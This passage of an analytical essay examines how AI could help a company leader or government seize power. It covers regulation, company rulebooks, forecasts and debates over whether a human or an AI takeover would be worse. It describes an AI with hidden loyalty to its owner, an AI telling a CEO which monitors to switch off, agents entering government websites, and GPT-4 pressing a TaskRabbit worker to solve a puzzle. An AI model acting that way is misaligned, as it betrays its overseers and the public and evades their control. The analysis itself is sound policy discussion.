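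OpenAI also failed to notice that its agents had got into websites of the Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the stock market. Transluce, an independent laboratory, discovered this. The discovery is an encouraging sign that outsiders could detect a plot, but these agents left traces on other people's computers, and a model that quietly favours its owner may leave none outside the company.

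### Money for elections

The AI industry has become a large political donor. Leading the Future, a group that opposes strict state regulation of AI, said it had raised $125 million in 2025. Its main backers are the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Brockman, who gave $25 million with his wife. The couple gave another $25 million to MAGA Inc., the main fundraising group that supports Trump. One of Leading the Future's first targets was Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act, and was running for Congress. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

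These sums are large for a young industry, but $125 million would be less than 1% of the almost $16 billion that candidates and groups spent on the 2024 federal elections. The money can matter much more in a single primary, where a few million dollars may exceed everything the candidates raise themselves.

The political spending is legal, and the donors are working against each other, which is nearly the opposite of one actor capturing politics by funding every side. Brockman has told Wired that his donations serve OpenAI's mission of benefiting humanity, while his critics think they serve the company's own interests. Both may be true, and the amounts donated are not enough to decide the question.

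Groups such as Leading the Future have to name their donors, but Public First Action does not, and Anthropic announced its gift to that group voluntarily. Disclosure rules also would not cover the methods in the scenarios, such as a company's AI giving one candidate better advice than another, or a feed showing slightly more good news about an ally.

### What the companies' own rules forbid

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution, which the company uses to train its general-access Claude models, counts a group of people using AI to seize power illegitimately among the worst possible outcomes. It includes Anthropic and its employees among the people who might try. The constitution says Claude should think of itself as one of the "many hands" that such seizures have needed in the past, and refuse to help even if the request comes from Anthropic. Helping anyone gain illegitimate control on an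 extreme scale is one of the few things Claude must never do.

In less extreme cases, Claude has to judge whether an attempt to gain power is legitimate. It should consider whether the process is fair or relies on fraud, coercion or evasion of the law. It should also consider whether courts, elections and the press can still hold whoever gains power to account, and whether the actor is open about what it is doing. The Omegas would fail the last test because they worked in secret from the first weekend, but an AI that saw only one of their invoices could not detect this.

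The constitution also says that if anyone, including a company leader, bypasses Anthropic's official procedures, Claude should stop helping but should not deceive people, sabotage their work or resist retraining. This prevents an AI from using those methods whenever it suspects a coup, but it also means that a chief executive who controls the computers could retrain a model that refuses, or use a different one. Anthropic has specialised models that the constitution does not fully cover.

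OpenAI has no single clause as explicit, but in its 2018 charter it promises to avoid uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power". Its Model Spec, the public rulebook for how its models should behave, rules out using them for mass surveillance, large-scale manipulation or eroding participation in civic life. These commitments would apply to many of the methods in the scenarios, but a patient actor who avoided those methods and only gave good advice to influential people might stay within the rules.

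Published rules give outsiders something to compare a model's behaviour with, even if the company's leaders are dishonest. An unexplained willingness to help one particular person would breach those rules, but it might pass for a design choice if no rules had been published.

### What the law would bring to light

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, places its main duties on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including those from models they use only internally. They must also send regular summaries of the risks from internal use to the state's Office of Emergency Services. This is probably the closest American law comes to requiring developers to tell the authorities about a powerful model the public has never seen.

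The law's narrow definition of catastrophic risk weakens it. The definition covers only a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, and only if an AI helps with weapons of mass destruction, commits serious crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or evades control. An obedient AI could make its owner the most influential person in the country without doing any of this. The law mainly targets misuse by outsiders and AI takeover, so it would cover a human takeover only by accident.

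New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires similar frameworks from companies of the same size. Companies must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The fine for a first violation is up to $1 million, about a millionth of OpenAI's $852 billion valuation in May. The investigation leading to a fine might greatly worry someone who expected to rule a country, even though the fine itself would not.

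| Rule | What it might reveal | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Company rulebooks | A public model that breaks its own published rules | Internal models with different instructions |
| Pre-release access | Dangerous abilities in a model about to go on sale | Models the company never plans to sell |
| White House accord | Faults that auditors report to the board | Anything the board keeps to itself |
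| SB 53 | Risks from internal models, reported confidentially to the state | A quiet seizure of power with no mass casualties |
| RAISE Act | Safety incidents, within three days | A secret loyalty that causes no incident |

Employees may be more useful than any of these reports. SB 53 protects staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents if they warn the authorities of a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. Large developers must also give them an anonymous way to raise concerns inside the company. If they accuse an officer or director, the company does not have to show that person the complaint, which is a sensible precaution in case senior leaders are involved in the plot. An engineer who trains models but has no safety duties may fall outside these protections, although California's general labour law protects anyone who reports a crime. The RAISE Act has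 no whistleblower protections of its own, so whistleblowers must rely on New York's general labour law.

These whistleblower protections help only if an employee knows that something is wrong. In Kastner's scenario, the chief executive never tells an engineer what he is doing, because he can ask Agent-3 instead. As companies hand more of their research to AI, fewer employees will be in a position to notice wrongdoing and report it.

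## How forecasters and readers have judged the scenarios

In *Paths to extreme power concentration*, a post in Forethought's newsletter, the pseudonymous writer nonplus (2026) estimates a chance of about 23% that fewer than 25 people will end up controlling humanity's future. The post assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that researchers solve alignment.

More than half of this risk involves a head of government. In one of the two largest routes, an autocracy overtakes the democracies in AI. Its ruler doesn't need a coup at home, so the hard part is getting ahead of other countries. In the other, the head of a democratic government teams up with a leading AI company, combining the government's legal authority and armed force with the company's AI.

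Routes that involve only a company leader make up about 8 of the 23 percentage points. Nonplus doesn't put this figure higher mainly because such a leader would have to overcome the government of the company's home country, which is likely to notice the danger and is strong enough to intervene. The chief executive in Kastner's scenario avoids this obstacle because officials see a successful company but not its AI's hidden loyalty. The 8-point estimate therefore depends a good deal on how much governments can learn about what happens inside companies.

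According to The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals* (2026), Altman named dominance by one company as one of three ways the development of superintelligence might end. That company would become powerful enough to shut out its rivals and "melt everyone else's GPUs", the chips that run their AI.

Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, suggests that a government might fail to stop such a company because it would hesitate to confront the company whose AI defended it. Just as police need cars to catch criminals in cars, people will need AI to protect them from fraud, propaganda and drones that use AI, and eventually every army would depend on it. But Cotra notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have stayed within a few months of each other, which makes it harder for one of them to dominate.

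### Why the estimates are hard to compare

Members of the AI Futures Project's team guessed that the chance of a chief executive becoming dictator was between 2% and 20%. The 8% estimate falls within that range, but the estimates are for different outcomes and rest on different assumptions.

| Source | Outcome | Assumption | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| nonplus | Fewer than 25 people control the future | Superintelligence this century, with alignment solved | About 23% |
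| nonplus | The same, through a company leader only | The same | About 8% |
| AI Futures Project | A chief executive uses AI to become dictator | No AI takeover | 2–20% |

Futures without an AI takeover might include some in which nobody builds superintelligence, where a chief executive would have much less chance of becoming dictator. Nonplus leaves out futures without superintelligence. The two sources may also classify the same event differently. If a chief executive and a president seized power together and the executive later pushed the president aside, nonplus would probably count this as a joint route, while the AI Futures Project might count it as a chief executive becoming dictator.

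Colleagues who work on the same scenarios disagree widely, with estimates ranging from 2% to 20%. AI Futures Project adds that the probability is higher if it includes a small group seizing power together. A group has more ways into a company's systems and leaves fewer people outside the plot who might report it. But powerful AI may make human allies unnecessary, and many of today's most prominent authoritarian regimes look more like the work of one person who used others without telling them much about the plan.

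A reader can turn nonplus's 23% into an overall probability by multiplying it by the chance that its assumptions hold. If superintelligence has an 80% chance of arriving this century, and researchers would then have a 50% chance of solving alignment, the overall chance that fewer than 25 people take control in this way is about 9%. For company leaders alone, it is about 3%. If the chance of solving alignment is only 10%, the 9% chance falls below 2%.

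That lower figure would not be reassuring, because most of the difference comes from futures in which the AI obeys nobody. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) expect human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with methods like today's. In *The Problem*, they set out the position of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that has long warned about AI takeover. If they are right, the would-be dictators in these scenarios could not control the superintelligence they plan to use.

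### How much rests on intuition

Nonplus describes the estimates, which have wide ranges, as a mixture of gut feeling and a simple model whose inputs are more detailed gut feelings. Breaking a guess into parts shows other people where they disagree, but small changes in the parts can greatly change the result. If a route has four steps, each with a 50% chance of happening given the ones before it, the whole route has a chance of about 6%. At 60% per step, the total rises to 13%, and at 40% it falls below 3%. Few people could say with confidence whether a president's chance of winning over a company is 40% or 60%.

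Even one person may give very different figures. Bensinger and colleagues quote Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited AI scientists, as saying he would tell governments there was a 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity within 20 years. On another occasion, he said he actually thought the existential threat was above 50%.

The forum post *concentration risk is probably more important than alignment* gives a much higher figure than nonplus for a related danger. It puts the chance that current trends lead to stable autocracy by default at more than 50%, because AI may displace workers faster than public awareness, legislation and democratic pressure can respond. A simulation suggests that the opportunity to intervene closes around 2027, though the author expects to be wrong in specific ways. An autocracy's ruling class can have far more than 25 people, and the definition of extreme power concentration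 that Stead and Hobbs use doesn't specify a number of people.

Surveys cover more people but usually ask broader questions. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. More than half thought authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations deserved substantial or extreme concern. The question measured concern rather than probability, and existing dictatorships could justify that concern even if no one builds superintelligence.

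### The Omega story with real companies

Some readers have judged Tegmark's story on its plausibility, and others on whether its outcome is desirable. Impett doubted the engineering, while Mind Matters mocked the supposedly better world at the end. Tegmark himself asks whether readers would want the Omegas to succeed. The answer may depend on who the Omegas are, and the book makes them fictional characters with good intentions.

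*AGI achieved internally* (Thompson, 2023) is an annotated web version of the Omegas story that lets readers replace the fictional team with a real company. Buttons change the Omegas and Prometheus to OpenAI and GPT-7 or to Google DeepMind and Gemini 5, and another button restores the original. Thompson had GPT-4 write the code for the buttons and left some awkward grammar where the names changed.

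Thompson's notes compare the story with what AI could do six years after Tegmark published it. He mentions an episode of *The Flintstones* that Microsoft generated in March 2023 and an episode of *South Park* that Fable Studios generated that July as counterparts to the animated film Prometheus makes. He links to a new automatic dubbing service as a counterpart to the Omegas' films, in which the characters' lips match every language. He also cites Mustafa Suleyman's proposed test of whether an AI can make $1 million, an amount the Omegas' AI earns in a day.

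Some of the notes show differences between the story and real AI models. The Omegas keep Prometheus off the internet, but Thompson points out that many models already had web access in 2023. He compares Pandora's Box with the virtual machine in which GPT-4 ran its own code, which had 16 processor cores and 55 gigabytes of memory. The Omegas' box was much more restrictive, since it accepted one file and returned one document. Prometheus does small jobs on MTurk, and Thompson notes that testers of GPT-4 used a similar marketplace, TaskRabbit. In that test, however, GPT-4 tried to get a human worker to solve a puzzle for it.

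These comparisons make the story's technology look less fanciful than it did in 2017, but they provide little evidence about whether anyone could keep the secret or win the elections. Using real companies' names adds no evidence against either company, because Tegmark invented the deceptions. It does make his question harder to dismiss, since a reader who was happy to let the Omegas run the world may feel differently about a company they pay every month.

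### Is secrecy the main danger?

The AI Futures Project treats its scenario largely as a warning about what companies can hide. It recommends more openness and supervision, and a monitoring system that no single person or AI fully understands, so that nobody could disable all of it. The chief executive in Kastner's scenario succeeds partly because his AI assistant knows the company's systems well enough to tell him which monitors to switch off.

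But some routes need much less secrecy. The AI Futures Project describes a company leader whose AI is loyal to him because its written instructions are vague about who has final authority. Some employees notice, but they are either loyal to him too or feel powerless to intervene. An outside inspector could read the same instructions and find nothing plainly illegal. Publishing them would help only if someone had the authority and the will to object.

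Nonplus's estimates also suggest that secrecy is only part of the problem. An autocrat who overtakes the democracies might hide the programme from foreign spies but would not need to hide a desire to rule. A president working with a company could publicly defend much of the arrangement as national security. Secrecy matters most for a company leader acting alone, because the government could step in if it found out.

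### The case for building it first

Readers can also take the story as a reason to hurry. Those who think somebody is going to build Prometheus may prefer that the Omegas do it rather than a dictator. OpenAI's founders reasoned this way about Google, and Aschenbrenner and Amodei have since argued that democracies must stay ahead of authoritarian states.

O'Sullivan, who teaches digital humanities at University College Cork, objects in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (Noema, December 2025) that this argument gives every developer the same excuse. One company can point to China, another to a competitor that releases models without proper safeguards, and all of them to some unknown rival. O'Sullivan writes that "Speed becomes safety, and caution becomes recklessness," and thinks this leaves no room for a real pause or for democratic debate.

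Another problem with the argument is that if five developers each believe that only they can be trusted with superintelligence, at least four of them are wrong, and all five have a reason to race. A developer's confidence in its own good intentions therefore gives outsiders little reason to trust it, since the other four are just as confident. The fifth could still be right, and a democracy might well use the technology better than a dictatorship.

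Warnings about a seizure of power might have the same effect on politicians. One reader of the report on AI-enabled coups imagined leaders responding by putting their own allies in charge of AI companies, so that any coup would at least come from their own side. Another replied that only one small group can win such a contest, so almost everyone would do better to cooperate in preventing it. That reply is convincing for most people, but it may be less so for a president who already has a good chance of winning.

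Bensinger and colleagues reject the race for a different reason, and want governments to stop anyone from trying to build a superintelligence. If nobody knows how to make one obey, the first developer to build it cannot choose how to use it, so the developer's ideals matter little. Supporters of building first have to believe either that alignment will be solved in time or that they are more likely than their rivals to solve it.

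### A distraction from open power

O'Sullivan's larger complaint is that talk about superintelligence benefits the companies building it. Their leaders warn of a catastrophe and present themselves as the only people who can prevent it, which helps justify enormous investment and light regulation. Meanwhile, AI already directs the movements of warehouse workers, helps police choose which neighbourhoods to patrol and exposes badly paid moderators to the worst material on the internet. O'Sullivan thinks governments give too much attention to imaginary systems and too little to these.

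O'Sullivan's examples include Britain's Frontier AI Taskforce, which concentrated on extreme risks, and an American executive order that placed its strictest duties on the largest models. The American example was out of date by the time he wrote, because President Trump had revoked the order in January 2025. O'Sullivan also argues that the predicted date for human-level AI has been pushed back for decades, always staying close enough to attract money. That was a fair criticism of many forecasts, but it is harder to apply to current ones now that METR has measured AI speeding up research inside a leading company.

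His account of motives also has limits. An idea can be true even if companies profit from it, and not everyone who spreads this one has a commercial motive. MIRI's researchers, for example, argue that nobody should build superintelligence. O'Sullivan concedes that abstract work on superintelligence has helped clarify questions of control and long-term risk, but he thinks it paid too little attention to how real AI systems develop.

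Stories about a human takeover also differ from the ones he mainly criticises because the danger comes from company leaders themselves, so an executive can hardly use Kastner's scenario to argue for less supervision of executives. Hadshar's problem profile for 80,000 Hours begins with present inequality: more than 800 million people live on less than $3 a day, and almost six billion live in countries without free and fair elections. She adds that power is still fairly spread out in some respects, since no country earns more than a quarter of the world's income and no company earns as much as 1%.

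O'Sullivan's criticism still applies to the secrecy in the scenarios. Readers who expect a hidden laboratory may overlook a public transfer of power. In a December 2025 interview with Qureshi, Hadshar argued that power could become extremely concentrated through gradual changes as well as deliberate seizures. In the gradual case, a small elite would end up making the important decisions without anyone staging a coup.

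Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, explain how people could lose their influence without anyone plotting to seize power. They argue that economies, states and cultures have served human interests mainly because they could not function without people. As AI replaces workers, companies grow richer and use their money to influence laws and public opinion, which helps them replace more workers. A government that relies on taxes from AI profits has less need to please its citizens. Each company and ministry may act for ordinary reasons, and those that hold back from replacing people with AI fall behind.

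This process might have no conspirator to expose, but it could make a later conspiracy easier. Once a government no longer depends on its citizens' work or taxes, a small group that took it over would have little to fear from a strike.

O'Sullivan's proposals include public or cooperative ownership of some computing resources, proof that a system is safe before it is used, and citizens' assemblies with real authority over controversial uses of AI. Several of these would also make it harder to seize power secretly, so the disagreement is more about which dangers people should worry about than about what they should do.

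### Would a human takeover be worse?

Preventing a human takeover and preventing an AI takeover may sometimes require different measures, so it matters which would be worse. In a rough note for Forethought, Tom Davidson leans towards thinking a human takeover would be. He argues that evolution often rewarded people for selfishness, and that everyday life still does when selfish behaviour goes undetected. In his view, AI developers can reward kindness far more consistently, and can monitor their systems' behaviour and even some of their reasoning.

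The comparison becomes harder because it concerns only the people and AIs that actually seize power. Suppose moral character follows a bell curve, with the average person at 0 and about two-thirds of people between −1 and 1. Suppose also that the average future AI scores 1, but AI is so uncertain that two-thirds of the possibilities lie between −2 and 4. If only those scoring below −2 would seize power, the humans who did so would average about −2.4 and the AIs about −3.6. AIs would be better than humans on average, but those that seized power would be worse than the humans who did, because the possible values of AIs vary much more.

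Davidson makes a version of this argument, then partly withdraws it. Whether someone seizes power may depend less on their ultimate goals than on whether they respect the law and other people's freedom. An AI could lack that respect and still care about human welfare. In the extreme case, if willingness to seize power were unrelated to the scores, the average AI that took over would still score 1. A human who seized power would be more likely to be self-obsessed and callous, though Davidson adds that a ruler with unlimited wealth would have fewer practical reasons to mistreat anyone.

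He also expects an AI capable of taking over the world to be too intelligent to make certain disastrous mistakes, such as mishandling threats from a rival. A human ruler could avoid the same mistakes by listening to AI advice, so the AI's advantage is smaller than it first seems, unless the ruler is too proud to listen.

### Objections to Davidson's comparison

Readers on the forum LessWrong questioned both halves of the comparison. One pointed out that AI systems often learn a different goal from the one their trainers intended. Another replied that this was largely beside the point, because Davidson expects AIs to care about things people would recognise, not necessarily the things people tell them to care about. The critic accepted the distinction. In simple cases, researchers can usually work out what a system has learned, for example, that it identifies rulers instead of tumours. But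 the critic suspected that the goals of more complex systems would be harder to recognise, and admitted that this was only an intuition.

The commenter evhub agreed with Davidson about a world where alignment is easy, but not about one where it is hard. Evhub thought that training that rewards results, as OpenAI used for its o1 model, would probably lead to the hard case. Davidson asked whether hard alignment would make a takeover worse or only more likely. Evhub answered that it would do both, because the difficulty of alignment affects the AI's goals as well as whether it rebels.

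Current models may also seem kind because nobody has tempted them to act otherwise. One reader expected AI agents with the same opportunities as people to behave much like people. Another guessed from simulated tests that Claude was more cooperative than the typical Western person, and that most other models were about the same or slightly worse. But the models had nothing to gain or lose in those tests. A third reader admitted to muttering "Claude for President" when frustrated with the government. Claude said it would be extremely hesitant to take power when asked about a temporary role as humanity's guardian. That is the right answer, but an AI that wanted power would also have good reason to give it.

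The most serious objection is that an AI with unpredictable goals might kill everyone as a side effect, whereas hardly any competent person wants humanity to die out. Forethought's defenders in the discussion answered that history offers limited reassurance because no human has ever had absolute power. Even Hitler needed other people's cooperation, but a ruler who could replace everyone with machines might kill almost the entire population.

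The critic replied that survivors could still hope for a better world later, while extinction is permanent. People also tend to want things from other people, such as love, admiration or fear, so even a cruel ruler has some reason to keep them alive. The defenders doubted this, because AI companions might one day be funnier and more attractive than human ones. On extinction alone, the critic seems to have the better case. The comparison is less clear for anyone who thinks some lives under a sadistic ruler would be worse than no life.

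Another reader focused on the cases that alignment research might change, where developers only just succeed or only just fail. An AI that narrowly escaped control might have kept many decent values, so a typical AI takeover could be a poor guide to what happens if the research falls slightly short.

### What follows if one is less bad

One reader of the report on AI-enabled coups noticed an awkward consequence of assuming that a human takeover would destroy a tenth of the future's value and an AI takeover all of it. If the chance of an AI takeover is above 10%, and a human takeover would reliably prevent it, the human takeover looks like the better option.

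The reply was that a coup attempt makes an AI takeover easier, because conspirators have to trust their AI with so much. If the AI still obeys them, alignment was probably already going well and an AI takeover was unlikely anyway. A successful human takeover would then mostly replace futures in which nobody took over. An international race could also continue after the coup and bring back the risk of an AI takeover.

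Some people doubt that it is worth distinguishing takeovers by people from takeovers by AIs, and Hadshar reports two of their objections in *New 80k problem profile*. The first is that most takeovers would probably involve both people and AIs seeking power, so observers might not be able to tell at the time which was winning. The second is that most of the future's value might be lost either way. The first objection fits Kastner's scenario, in which even the chief executive cannot be sure which kind of takeover he has started.

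Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* helps explain what could be lost even under a fairly decent ruler. When fewer people hold power, fewer sets of values shape the future. This has some benefits, but one cost is that people with different values lose the chance to trade, each giving up what they care about less. A single ruler who despised nobody could still neglect everything he or she had never thought to value.

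Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, has little patience for even considering rule by AI. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, has supplied much of the money and many of the people for research on AI risk. Williams thinks the movement is too closely tied to AI companies and too willing to hand the future over to AI, and wants humanists to take the lead instead. Davidson does not recommend a handover in his note, and he regards an AI takeover as a serious danger. But a reader who remembered only that AI might be the kinder ruler could easily conclude that a handover is a good idea.
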